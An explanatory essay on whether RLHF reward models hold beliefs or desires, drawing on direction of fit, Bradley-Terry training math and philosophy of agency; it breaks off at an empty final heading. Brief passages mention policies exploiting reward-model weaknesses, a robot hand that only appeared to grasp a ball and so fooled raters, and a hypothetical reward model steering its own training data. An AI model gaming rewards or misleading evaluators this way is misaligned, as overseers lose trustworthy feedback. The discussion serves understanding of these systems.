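# Does a reward model want anything? Direction of fit in systems that predict human preferences

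## Beliefs, desires and reward models: the question

Philosophers use the term "direction of fit" for a difference between beliefs and desires: a belief ought to match the world, while a desire is something for the world to match. The usual illustration comes from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list has butter on it but his basket holds margarine, nothing is wrong with the list, and Anscombe placed the mistake "in the man's performance". If the detective's list has butter on it, the list itself is mistaken.

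The two men also correct the mistake differently. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the detective corrects his list. The shopper has to go back for butter. If he changed "butter" to "margarine" on his list, it would match the basket, but he would not have done the shopping. *Against representations with two directions of fit*, a paper on later uses of the idea, points out that when everything goes well, the shopping list, basket and record all contain the same items, and only a failure shows the difference between the two lists.

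Beliefs, like the detective's list, have mind-to-world fit: when a belief and the world disagree, the belief should change. Desires, like the shopper's list, have world-to-mind fit: the world should change to match the desire. A belief succeeds if it is true, and a desire succeeds if it is satisfied. The labels are easy to read backwards. "Mind-to-world" is short for "mind-to-fit-world", and the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone admitted in 1992 that he had some difficulty remembering that it does not mean the mind influences the world. Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit", and Moran and Stone argued in 2009 that even the idea is missing from her book. The shopping example still works well enough despite that dispute, since it compares the items listed with the items bought whichever man has the list.

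Assertions and orders have a direction of fit, as mental states do, and arguably so do some artefacts. *Against representations with two directions of fit* mentions speed indicators, which ought to match the speed of the car, and speed limit signs, which the car ought to match. An indicator and a sign can both read 50 and still differ in direction of fit. So we can ask about the direction of fit of a neural network's numerical output without first deciding whether the network has a mind.

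### Raters, reward models and policies

A reward model is a neural network that stands in for human judges while developers train another AI system. It is part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with people, called raters, who see two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the example of a person who asked who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred the longer answer. The training data includes that choice but not the reason for it.

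A reward model takes a prompt and a single output and returns a number, called a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that produces the score. They then train it until the outputs that raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The training formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

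The policy is the model that writes the answers. The reward model scores its answers to new prompts, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards. But developers have to train the reward model on people's preferences. Because it may have learned them badly, developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

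A reward model stands in for human judges because people don't have time to judge everything a system does in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and game-playing programs, sometimes on behaviour that is hard to reward with a hand-written rule, such as a backflip. The training involved hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so instead of judging every attempt, people compared clips one or two seconds long. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough for the backflip.

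Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general-purpose language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, trained a reward model on rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say that the reward model captured the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

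Reward models that predict human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check the answer. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies one by one. Lambert notes in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that developers mix these sources and rarely separate them cleanly. According to Lambert's textbook, even models trained heavily on checkable answers still go through large amounts of training from human feedback. The question about belief and desire arises most clearly for reward models that predict preferences. A program that checks whether an answer equals 77 doesn't predict anyone's preferences, so there is little temptation to call its output a belief about anyone.

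### One list in two hands

Reward models are puzzling because developers make them like the detective's list but use them like the shopper's. If the reward model gives "Jacob Zuma" the higher score and the rater picks Ramaphosa, the score is mistaken, so training changes the reward model and the rater's choice stands. But if the policy writes "Jacob Zuma" and gets a low score, training changes the policy and leaves the reward model as it is.

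The network can be used as a record and as an instruction at the same time. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy to earn high predicted reward while they continued to correct the predictions with new human comparisons.

In a variation on Anscombe's story that is close to the reward model's case, the detective's record goes to a household assistant with orders to buy everything on it. The record is unchanged, but a mismatch between it and the new basket is now the assistant's mistake. If the detective had written "margarine" when the man bought butter, the assistant would carry out the order perfectly by buying margarine, even though the list was false as a record. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because the detective writes down purchases that have already happened, whereas a reward model has to predict choices between outputs that no rater has seen, and many of its errors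 will be in those predictions.

### Four answers

One answer is that the score is a belief about raters. This fits the way developers train the reward model, and Christiano and colleagues say that their reward estimate can be read as a "preference-predictor". Any desires then belong to the raters, or to the developers who decided to give raters what they like. A waiter can know that Nora always takes tea without wanting tea himself. The difficulty is that the policy's training uses the score as a target rather than as information about raters. A defender can reply that people often act on beliefs about each other's tastes, and that such a belief remains a belief however much depends on it.

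When engineers describe using a reward model to train a policy, they call it an objective, which sounds like something wanted. Liu and colleagues use the term "surrogate objective", and Lambert uses "proxy objectives". Whether the score could be a desire depends on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act to bring something about. Rival theories define desire mainly in terms of pleasure, the appearance of goodness, what draws a person's attention, or a role in learning from reward. A reward model only outputs a number, so it is a poor candidate if desires are dispositions to act, but a more promising one if desiring something consists in using representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

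*Against representations with two directions of fit* gives a simple argument against any representation having both directions of fit. If sound, it rules out treating the score as both a belief and a desire. Suppose a list of what is in a basket includes bananas, but the basket has none. If the list had both directions of fit, bananas should be removed from the list and added to the basket. The two would then disagree again, because the basket would have bananas and the list would not. Correcting both again would restore the original mismatch, and the cycle would repeat forever.

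The argument works only where the two directions concern the same content. A state might be a belief that one thing is so and a desire that something else be so, and the paper reports a widespread consensus that this is possible. For a reward model two suitable contents are easy to find: that raters would prefer this answer, and that the policy should give answers like it. If the score is wrong about raters, the score should change, and if the policy falls short, the policy should change. No regress gets going. Saying "both" is therefore coherent, though its defenders still have to show that the score really has the content about the policy, and that they have not read it in from the way developers use the number. (Ruth Millikan, who put Anscombe's list to a use of her own, holds that some simple signals describe and direct at once.)

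The remaining answer is that the score is neither a belief nor a desire. Even human psychology includes other states. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, point to intending, hoping, fearing and being uncertain, all of which have contents and arguably belong in neither class. They also doubt that direction of fit can define the difference between belief and desire. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a more specific reason by distinguishing having a function from having a goal. A heart has a function, which it can perform badly, but it has no goals. Butlin thinks the same is true of AlexNet, an image classifier that learned by comparing its outputs with correct labels. A reward model learns in much the same way, with raters' choices in place of the labels, so on this account it would have the function of predicting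 choices but no goals. That counts against desire more than against belief, since a classifier without goals might still represent pandas. The score could also have a direction of fit without being a belief or a desire, as a speed indicator does.

### What the score is about, what it does and whose it is

These answers are hard to compare because each conflates three things that can vary independently: the score's content, its function and its owner.

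The content of the high score for the Ramaphosa answer might be that the rater would pick that answer, that it is longer and more cautious than its rival, or that it is good. None of these readings makes the score a belief or a desire, because beliefs and desires can have the same content, as the shopper's list and the detective's list cover the same groceries. A state can also be about a preference without being one, like the waiter's knowledge of what Nora prefers.

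The role a score plays is separate from what it tracks. Butlin's slides on whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, distinguish two conditions on a state that evaluates something. The input condition concerns what the state tracks, and the output condition concerns the actions it motivates. Training on comparisons bears on the input condition because it ties scores to raters' choices, but it doesn't determine which actions, if any, the scores motivate. A researcher could run the same reward model over a thousand answers only to learn what raters like, without changing anything to fit the scores.

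Ownership is the easiest of the three to overlook. The words *desire* and *belief* refer to states that belong to somebody, and some definitions make this explicit. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which examines whether AI agents built on language models have either, quotes two such definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Each definition depends on the other, and both require a single agent that has the beliefs and desires and also acts.

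Training from human feedback divides these roles among several systems. The reward model produces the scores but never acts on them. The policy acts, but in the standard set-up it does not take the score as an input. Butlin observes that in simple training of this sort, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input and only changes the weights. If the score is a desire, it might belong to the reward model, the policy, the whole training system that contains them, or the people who run that system.

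Butlin's account of agency narrows the set of candidates only a little. He counts a system as an agent only if its learning has been sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs and its success over a whole episode. That generally excludes systems for bandit problems, in which an output has no influence on what comes next. Liu and colleagues note that many methods treat training from human feedback as a bandit problem, with each prompt independent of the others. But a policy writes its answer piece by piece, each piece becomes part of the input for the next, and the score evaluates the whole sequence. Described that way, the policy has a fair claim to be an agent. The reward model has a much weaker claim, because its scores don't affect which answer it scores next in its own training.

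## How a reward model is fitted to raters' choices

In the comparison about the president of South Africa, output A names Cyril Ramaphosa and output B is "Jacob Zuma". The network takes in the prompt with A and returns a score, then does the same with B. It scores each output without access to the other or to the rater's choice. Suppose A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.4.

To turn the two scores into a prediction, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert's textbook explains, the formula gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A reward model's score stands for the logarithm of this strength, which gives

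P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the scores and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 3 gives about 95%, and the gap of 0.6 in the example gives 0.646. So the reward model predicts that raters will pick A about 65% of the time.

Only now does the rater's choice come in. It determines the loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction did:

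loss = −log P(chosen output over rejected output)

The loss is 0.44 if the rater picked A and 1.04 if the rater picked B. A training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The table shows what would happen if the algorithm could move the two scores directly, each by a tenth of its gradient.

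| | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of that choice | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Loss | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| Gap between the scores after the step | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| New prediction that A wins | 66% | 62% |

The gap between the scores narrows if the rater picked B and widens a little if the rater picked A. It widens even though A already had the higher score, because the model had given B a 35% chance of being picked. In a real network, the algorithm changes the scores by adjusting weights that are also used to score every other output. A correction about South Africa may therefore also change the scores of answers about other presidents, or of long answers in general.

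One choice can't show that a 65% prediction was wrong, because the prediction allows B to win 35% of the time. The gap should match the proportion of raters who choose A. If 100 raters compared the two outputs and 65 picked A, a prediction of 65% would be right and training wouldn't change it. Each of the 65 choices of A would push the gap up by 0.35, each of the 35 choices of B would push it down by 0.65, and the pushes would cancel. With a single rater's choice there is no opposing push, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A network can then lower its loss by memorising its training comparisons instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. To avoid this, developers usually go through the data only once, according to Lambert's textbook. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine outputs at a time, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons per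 prompt. When they shuffled all these comparisons together, even one pass led to memorisation, so they processed each prompt's comparisons as a group.

The training step never corrects the rater, because the loss formula treats every choice as the right answer. A mistaken click changes the reward model as much as a carefully considered choice. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the data contained many choices that another contractor would have made differently. People do correct raters in other ways, and Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by other contractors, which is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed among themselves.

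Because training corrects the scores and not the raters, the scores have mind-to-world fit, but so does a speed indicator, which has no beliefs.

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that the size of an update depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the network's internal representations of the two outputs. The final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the features in that representation, so the gradient for its weights is the prediction error multiplied by the difference between the two sets of features. If one pair of outputs lies a tenth as far apart as another, the same error produces a tenth of the correction to those weights. A reward model may therefore learn slowly from a comparison between two similar answers, even when its prediction was badly wrong. *When Distance Distracts* proposes giving such pairs more weight in training.

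The formula also restricts which patterns of choice the scores can match. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its limitations that it doesn't allow ties and that it assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. But people's preferences can be cyclic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. If raters chose in this pattern, with 65% on the winning side each time, a reward model would fit their choices best by giving all three boxes the same score and predicting 50% for every pair. Philosophers and economists often treat transitivity as a mark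 of rational preference, and some, like Donald Davidson, treat it as part of what "preference" means. Transitivity is not a mark of rational preference in a reward model, because its scores, like any set of numbers, form an order whatever the network has learned.

### The missing zero

Adding the same constant to both scores changes no prediction. Scores of 6.0 and 5.4 differ by 0.6, as do scores of −1.0 and −1.6, so both pairs give response A a 65% chance of being chosen and produce the same loss. The constant can differ between prompts. Doubling the scores does change the prediction, because a gap of 1.2 raises that chance to 77%. Training therefore determines how far apart two scores should be but not where zero lies, or, in Liu and colleagues' terms, only differences in reward are identifiable from the data. A developer has to set zero by convention or use the scores only for comparing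 and ranking.

Before training the policy, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0. A score of −0.5 is therefore below the contractors' average. If the contractors had written worse answers, the same output might have had a positive score, even though the reward model's predictions about raters' choices would be the same.

The sign of a reward model's score therefore doesn't show whether raters liked or disliked an answer. Preferences are comparative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas "good" and "is desired" evaluate a single item. A dental patient may prefer a filling to an extraction and want neither. A rater choosing between two bad answers is in a similar position, and the reward model learns only which one the rater preferred, just as it would if both were excellent.

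The missing zero is also a problem for the belief reading. If a score were a belief that raters would like an answer, the belief should change from "they would" to "they wouldn't" at some score, but training doesn't set one. Lambert's textbook says in passing that reward models output the probability that an input is "of high quality", but the formula it derives gives a probability only for a pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that a single score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that anyone who needs a calibrated probability must convert the score in a further step. So if a reward model has beliefs about raters' choices, at least two scores are needed to express each belief.

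How much this weakens the desire reading depends on whether desires need a zero. Economists in the twentieth century came to treat preference as basic and utility as a number constructed to reflect it. Such utilities have an arbitrary zero, like temperatures in Celsius, but few people would conclude that someone whose choices fit a utility function has no desires. A preference could also be a difference in degree between two attitudes, so that preferring tea to coffee is favouring tea more. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this view because it gives each output its own score. But even on that view, training would determine only how much more the model favours one output than another, not whether it favours either. So the missing zero rules out likes and dislikes but not preferences, if a reward model can have any.

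Some reward models do have a zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper by researchers at NVIDIA, contrasts Bradley-Terry models with regression reward models, which learn to predict the rating a person gave to a single answer, often on a five-point scale. A predicted rating of 2 has a meaning without comparison to another answer, although whether 3 separates liking from disliking depends on how the raters understood the scale. Lambert's textbook also describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and output the probability that a solution is correct. For these models, 50% is a natural dividing line between correct and incorrect solutions, but not between liked and disliked ones.

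### Functions without goals

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed conditions for agency that a reward model seems to meet. He held that a system's output is an action when some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment, and the system learns to produce the output in that state partly because of the correlation. Butlin illustrates the conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because pecking in that state gets the bird something tasty, a connection forms between the state and the pecking. According to Dretske, the state has then become a thought or belief that there are red pellets ahead, and the pecking is an action. A thermostat does not meet the conditions because its designers built in the connection between cold and heating, so the thermostat did not learn it.

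Now take a reward model with an internal state that correlates with answers naming the current president. It learns to give high scores when it is in that state, and it learns this because raters tended to choose such answers. By Dretske's conditions, giving a high score would be an action and the state behind it a belief. (The belief would be about the answer. Whether the model also represents the rater is a separate matter.)

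Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet, because AlexNet, an image classifier that he says has a function but no goals, also meets them. As training adjusted AlexNet's weights, patterns of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas and, because of that correlation, to cause the output "panda".

His contrasting case is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. DQN estimates the value of each possible move, meaning the total future reward it can expect after making it. Nobody tells it the correct value. It receives only the change in the game's score and the next screen, and it corrects its estimate by

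R + γQ(next) − Q(current)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(current) is the estimated value of the move it has just made, Q(next) is the estimated value of the best move now available, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose a move earns nothing, so that R is 0, but leads to a screen from which the best move has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the old estimate was 4, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, and the estimate goes up. Over many games, credit for a reward passes back to the earlier moves that made it possible. DQN can therefore learn to make a worthless-looking move because of where it leads.

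Butlin adds this sensitivity to later effects to Dretske's conditions as a requirement for any agent, and he argues that it gives a system goals as well as functions. He models his account of functions on biology, where a trait's function is to do whatever caused natural selection to preserve it. Training similarly preserves some combinations of weights because of their effects. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes on to argue that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can even act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

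Reward models are on AlexNet's side of this line, although the match isn't perfect. AlexNet's labels give the correct output for each image, whereas a rater's choice shows only which of two outputs should score higher, and there is no correct score for either. Still, Liu and colleagues describe fitting a reward model as supervised learning with preferences as the labels, which is enough for Butlin's argument. The feedback concerns only the current pair, and the model's scores don't affect which pair comes next. Training keeps the weights that ranked outputs as raters did, so ranking outputs that way is their function.

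Developers sometimes train reward models in a way that lets scores affect later inputs. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, collected some of their comparisons from policies already trained on an earlier reward model's scores, so those scores helped determine which outputs raters compared next. A reward model that could exploit this might give high scores to bland answers, so that the policy would produce more of them and later choices would be easier to predict. DQN's learning algorithm could find such a strategy, but the Bradley-Terry loss can't reward it, because it evaluates each comparison separately and gives an earlier score no credit for making a later prediction easier. The feedback loop therefore doesn't give the reward model a goal. Butlin likewise says that AlexNet's learning method would be insensitive to the effect of its outputs on its inputs, even if there were one.

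### Goals from the starting model

AlexNet was trained from scratch, whereas a reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal. If that language model had goals, the reward model might have inherited them, and anyone who considered only the fitting stage would miss this.

On Butlin's account, whether a reward model inherits goals depends on how its starting model was trained. He denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, because their outputs don't affect their inputs during that training. He also denies that a system becomes an agent by learning to copy an agent's behaviour through supervised learning, even if the copy is perfect, because its learning was never sensitive to what its outputs lead to. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward models from a version of GPT-3 that had learned to imitate answers written by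 contractors, so by Butlin's standard it had no goals for them to inherit.

The case is harder when the starting model has itself been through reinforcement learning. Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after its training stops, so it would be arbitrary to treat such a model as a blank slate. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on his later work, reports that he now counts chatbots tuned with human feedback as agents, with the reservation that their training concerns single prompts rather than whole conversations. If a developer turns such a chatbot into a reward model, the earlier training explains why the chatbot chose one word in order to set up the next. It doesn't explain the scores in the same way, because the network no longer writes anything and a score doesn't set up a later step. The weights may retain some machinery for pursuing goals, but that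 doesn't make the scores actions in pursuit of them. Even if they were, that wouldn't be enough for a desire, which, according to the slides, Butlin thinks also requires a role in practical reasoning and a history that tends to make a system's desires cohere.

Many philosophers will reject the historical part of this argument. It seems odd to deny that a perfect copy of an agent is an agent when it behaves exactly as the original does. Anyone who agrees will want to examine what the starting model does now. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes experiments in which language models choose repeatedly between two options. Their choices are consistent and transitive, and involve quantitative trade-offs, so some people credit the models with goals and values. This transitivity is more interesting than a reward model's, because producing words doesn't guarantee it. Whether it amounts to desire is disputed.

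Some of a language model's value biases survive when it is turned into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on different language models favoured different values even after identical training on preferences. But a bias can exist without a goal, as in a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy. To show that a goal had also come through from the starting model, researchers would need to find scores that depart from raters' choices in ways that serve some end, and that change when a different departure would serve that end better.

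## What the scores are about: raters, answers or good answers

A high score from a reward model could mean that raters would choose the answer, that the answer is good, or only that it has features that went with being chosen in the training data. Whether a bias in the scores is a mistake, and what kind, depends on which of these the score means. Usually all three are true of the same answers, so the difference is easy to miss.

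Buying a gift for someone with different tastes shows the difference between thinking about the person, the gift and the gift's quality. Omar loves jazz and is choosing a record for his sister Ines, who loves opera. He might think that she would choose the *Tosca* on the counter, even though he finds it dull. If he instead thought it was a fine recording, he would be thinking about the record, not about her. A shop assistant who has never heard an opera or met Ines might have noticed only that records with a red sticker sell well.

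Only Omar's thought about what Ines would choose is a metarepresentation, a representation of another representation, because it is about her preference, which is a mental state with its own content. This holds only if "would choose" refers to her preference and not just to the movement of her hand. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions a dispute in psychology over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour. The same doubt applies to reward models, since a network might predict which answer a rater will click on without representing anything in the rater's mind.

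### Signals about other representations

Shea (2012) argued in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational* that even quite simple signals in the brain can be metarepresentations. His example is a signal from dopamine neurons. A 2014 blog post about the paper, with the same title, describes the experiments behind it, in which monkeys learned that a cue, such as a light or a sound, came about a second before a squirt of juice. After learning this, the monkeys' neurons fired more at the cue and did not respond to the juice. If juice came without the cue, they fired more, and if the cue came without juice, they fired less when the juice was due. So the signal corresponds to the difference between the reward that arrived and the reward the monkey expected.

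Shea counts a state as a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. In the blog post's example, a remark that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer is not a metarepresentation because it describes only the tag's form, but a remark that the price is lower than last week's is one because it concerns the tag's content. The dopamine signal also meets this condition. When a monkey expects four drops of juice and gets six, the signal is correct if the expectation was two drops too low.

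Shea considers ways to deflate this reading. One is to say that the signal is only about juice and means that there were two drops more than usual. But if the spout has always given six drops and the monkey wrongly expects four, "two drops more than usual" would be false, yet raising the expectation by two would be exactly the right response. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, extend Shea's argument to other prediction errors. They say the metarepresentational content explains why the update improves later predictions: the signal correctly indicated the error in an earlier one.

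Shea also discusses what the philosophers Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers say about metacognitive feelings, such as feeling unsure. Some animals learn to press an opt-out key on hard trials, which could be a response to their own uncertainty or only to what they are shown. If the task is to touch the longest of nine lines, an animal could do just as well with a rule that is only about the lines, touching the longest when it is much longer than the others and opting out otherwise. Similarly, a reward model's apparent knowledge of raters may be a rule about answers, such as a rule that longer ones score higher.

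A reward model's training error, rather than its score, is a close counterpart to the dopamine signal. When the model gives an answer a 65% chance of being chosen and a rater chooses it, the training algorithm uses an error of 0.35. If the prediction is a representation, then by Shea's argument the error is a metarepresentation, but it is about the model's own prediction rather than the rater's preference. We need a separate argument to establish what the score is about. Shea's method suggests looking for cases in which the candidate contents conflict and seeing which of them explains what training does.

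### Raters with false beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and approved. A high score for such a clip is correct if it means that raters would choose the clip, but false if it means that the clip shows a good grasp. If a reward model gave the clip a low score because the hand was empty, training on the raters' choices would push the score up.

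Someone could still insist that the score means "this is good" and is false here, just as a music student whose teacher has poor judgement ends up with false beliefs about music rather than true beliefs about the teacher. But the student could find out that her teacher had been half asleep during some lessons, and discount them. A standard reward model can't discount any rater's choice, because its loss treats every choice as right. This reply is weaker for a network that began as a language model, which may already have had some representation of quality for training to build on.

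Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators value separately from what they believe. In their model, the value of a piece of behaviour is a sum over its features, each weighted by how far it is present and how much the evaluator likes it. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, but calculated from the features the evaluator believes are present. Suppose grasping the ball is worth 10 and hovering is worth nothing. An evaluator who mistakes hovering for grasping gives feedback of 10. A system with a model of that mistake could correctly attribute the 10 to grasping. It would have to represent beliefs and preferences separately, which would make it a much clearer case of metarepresentation than an ordinary reward model. The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré admit that nobody can specify people's beliefs exactly.

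Raters' preferences can also depend on what they believe an AI system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. In a simplified version, a safe move earns 0, while a risky move leads to a position from which the agent can win 10 or lose 10. A rater who expects good play will prefer the risky move, but the safe move is better if the trained agent then picks the losing option more than half the time. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues changed participants' preferences by priming them with different beliefs about the agent's abilities.

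A reward model that receives only the clip cannot distinguish a rater who likes risk from one who trusts the driver. Some choices may not express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters' demographic and psychological traits barely predict how inconsistent they are, and that their inconsistency depends on the combination of rater and subject. A network could predict such choices statistically even if raters had no stable preference for it to represent.

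### One score for many raters

Most reward models learn from many people's choices without information about who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. It proves that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

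This order can contradict what most raters would choose. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair comes up equally often, the results are as follows.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B and A to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If the developers removed C from the data, A would overtake B even though no rater had changed their mind. A pooled score is therefore better read as "this does well against the other answers in the pool" than as "raters would choose this".

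Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing it and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2. But four out of five comparisons go against the information, so a reward model trained on them would learn to score answers that include it lower.

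According to *PEBS* (2026), a pooled reward model fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones. A pooled model would give the two answers about the same score, as it would if neither user cared. Omar would have a similar problem if he had to buy one record for Ines and a cousin who hates opera, and wrote down only that the family was neutral about *Tosca*.

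Some reward models keep more of this information by predicting a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons from two groups of raters, one instructed to prefer helpful and honest answers and the other to prefer answers that did not go along with harmful requests. The model detected the conflict even though the data did not show which group had made each comparison. Penalising answers with widely spread scores then made the model much less likely to prefer the output of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose predicted scores form several peaks more often where human ratings disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) goes further and makes the whole distribution of human judgements the prediction target.

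A predicted score distribution with two peaks is better evidence than a single number that the scores are about raters. One group of raters can find an answer excellent while another finds it terrible, though the answer itself can hardly be both. But the peaks might instead reflect uncertainty about the answer's quality, and a model trained only on anonymous choices has no input that distinguishes the two groups.

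### Telling the model who is judging

A more direct test is to keep the answer the same and change the rater. If a score is about Ines's preferences, it should change when the model receives Omar's record instead of hers.

Some reward models do this by design. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on a method called LoRe, which gives all users the same set of reward directions and each user a separate list of weights. A user's score for an answer is

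r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

where e(x, y) is the network's numerical summary of prompt x and answer y, V contains the shared directions, and w_u contains user u's weights. Suppose there are two directions, which happen to correspond to warmth and brevity. One answer measures 2 for warmth and 0 for brevity, and another the reverse. A user with weights of 1 and 0.2 gives them scores of 2 and 0.4, so the model predicts that she will pick the warm answer 83% of the time. For a user with the weights swapped, the prediction is 17%. The answers haven't changed, and neither has the network's summary of them.

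Other systems receive information about the rater as text or past choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that draws on a user's history of preferred and rejected answers. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) predicts the ratings of individual annotators. Including examples of an annotator's earlier ratings in the prompt was crucial to its performance.

Standard reward models are less accurate when only individual taste separates two answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good but only one meets a particular user's requirements. For questions about art and entertainment, for example, human evaluators gave the chosen and rejected answers average marks of 4.94 and 4.55 out of 5 for factuality, but 4.84 and 1.46 for meeting the user's requirements. The highest accuracy any model reached in any subject area was 75.94%,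 compared with 50% for guessing.

Ma and colleagues left the user's profile out of the input, so that figure is not evidence that the models had worked out what each user wanted. They attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between individual requirements and what people like in general. Omar would likewise do fairly well if he bought everyone a bestseller. Adding raw profiles made standard reward models less accurate, since their training had not prepared them for that kind of input.

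Changing Ines's beliefs would help to show whether a list of weights for her represents her preferences or only records which features go with her choices. Suppose she has been choosing clips of the hovering hand because she thinks it is holding the ball, and then somebody shows her a side view in which it isn't. A model that represents her as wanting the ball grasped, and as having been mistaken about the clips, should now predict that she will reject them. A list that only links her name to features of the clips would keep predicting her old choice until it was retrained.

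### Features and verdicts

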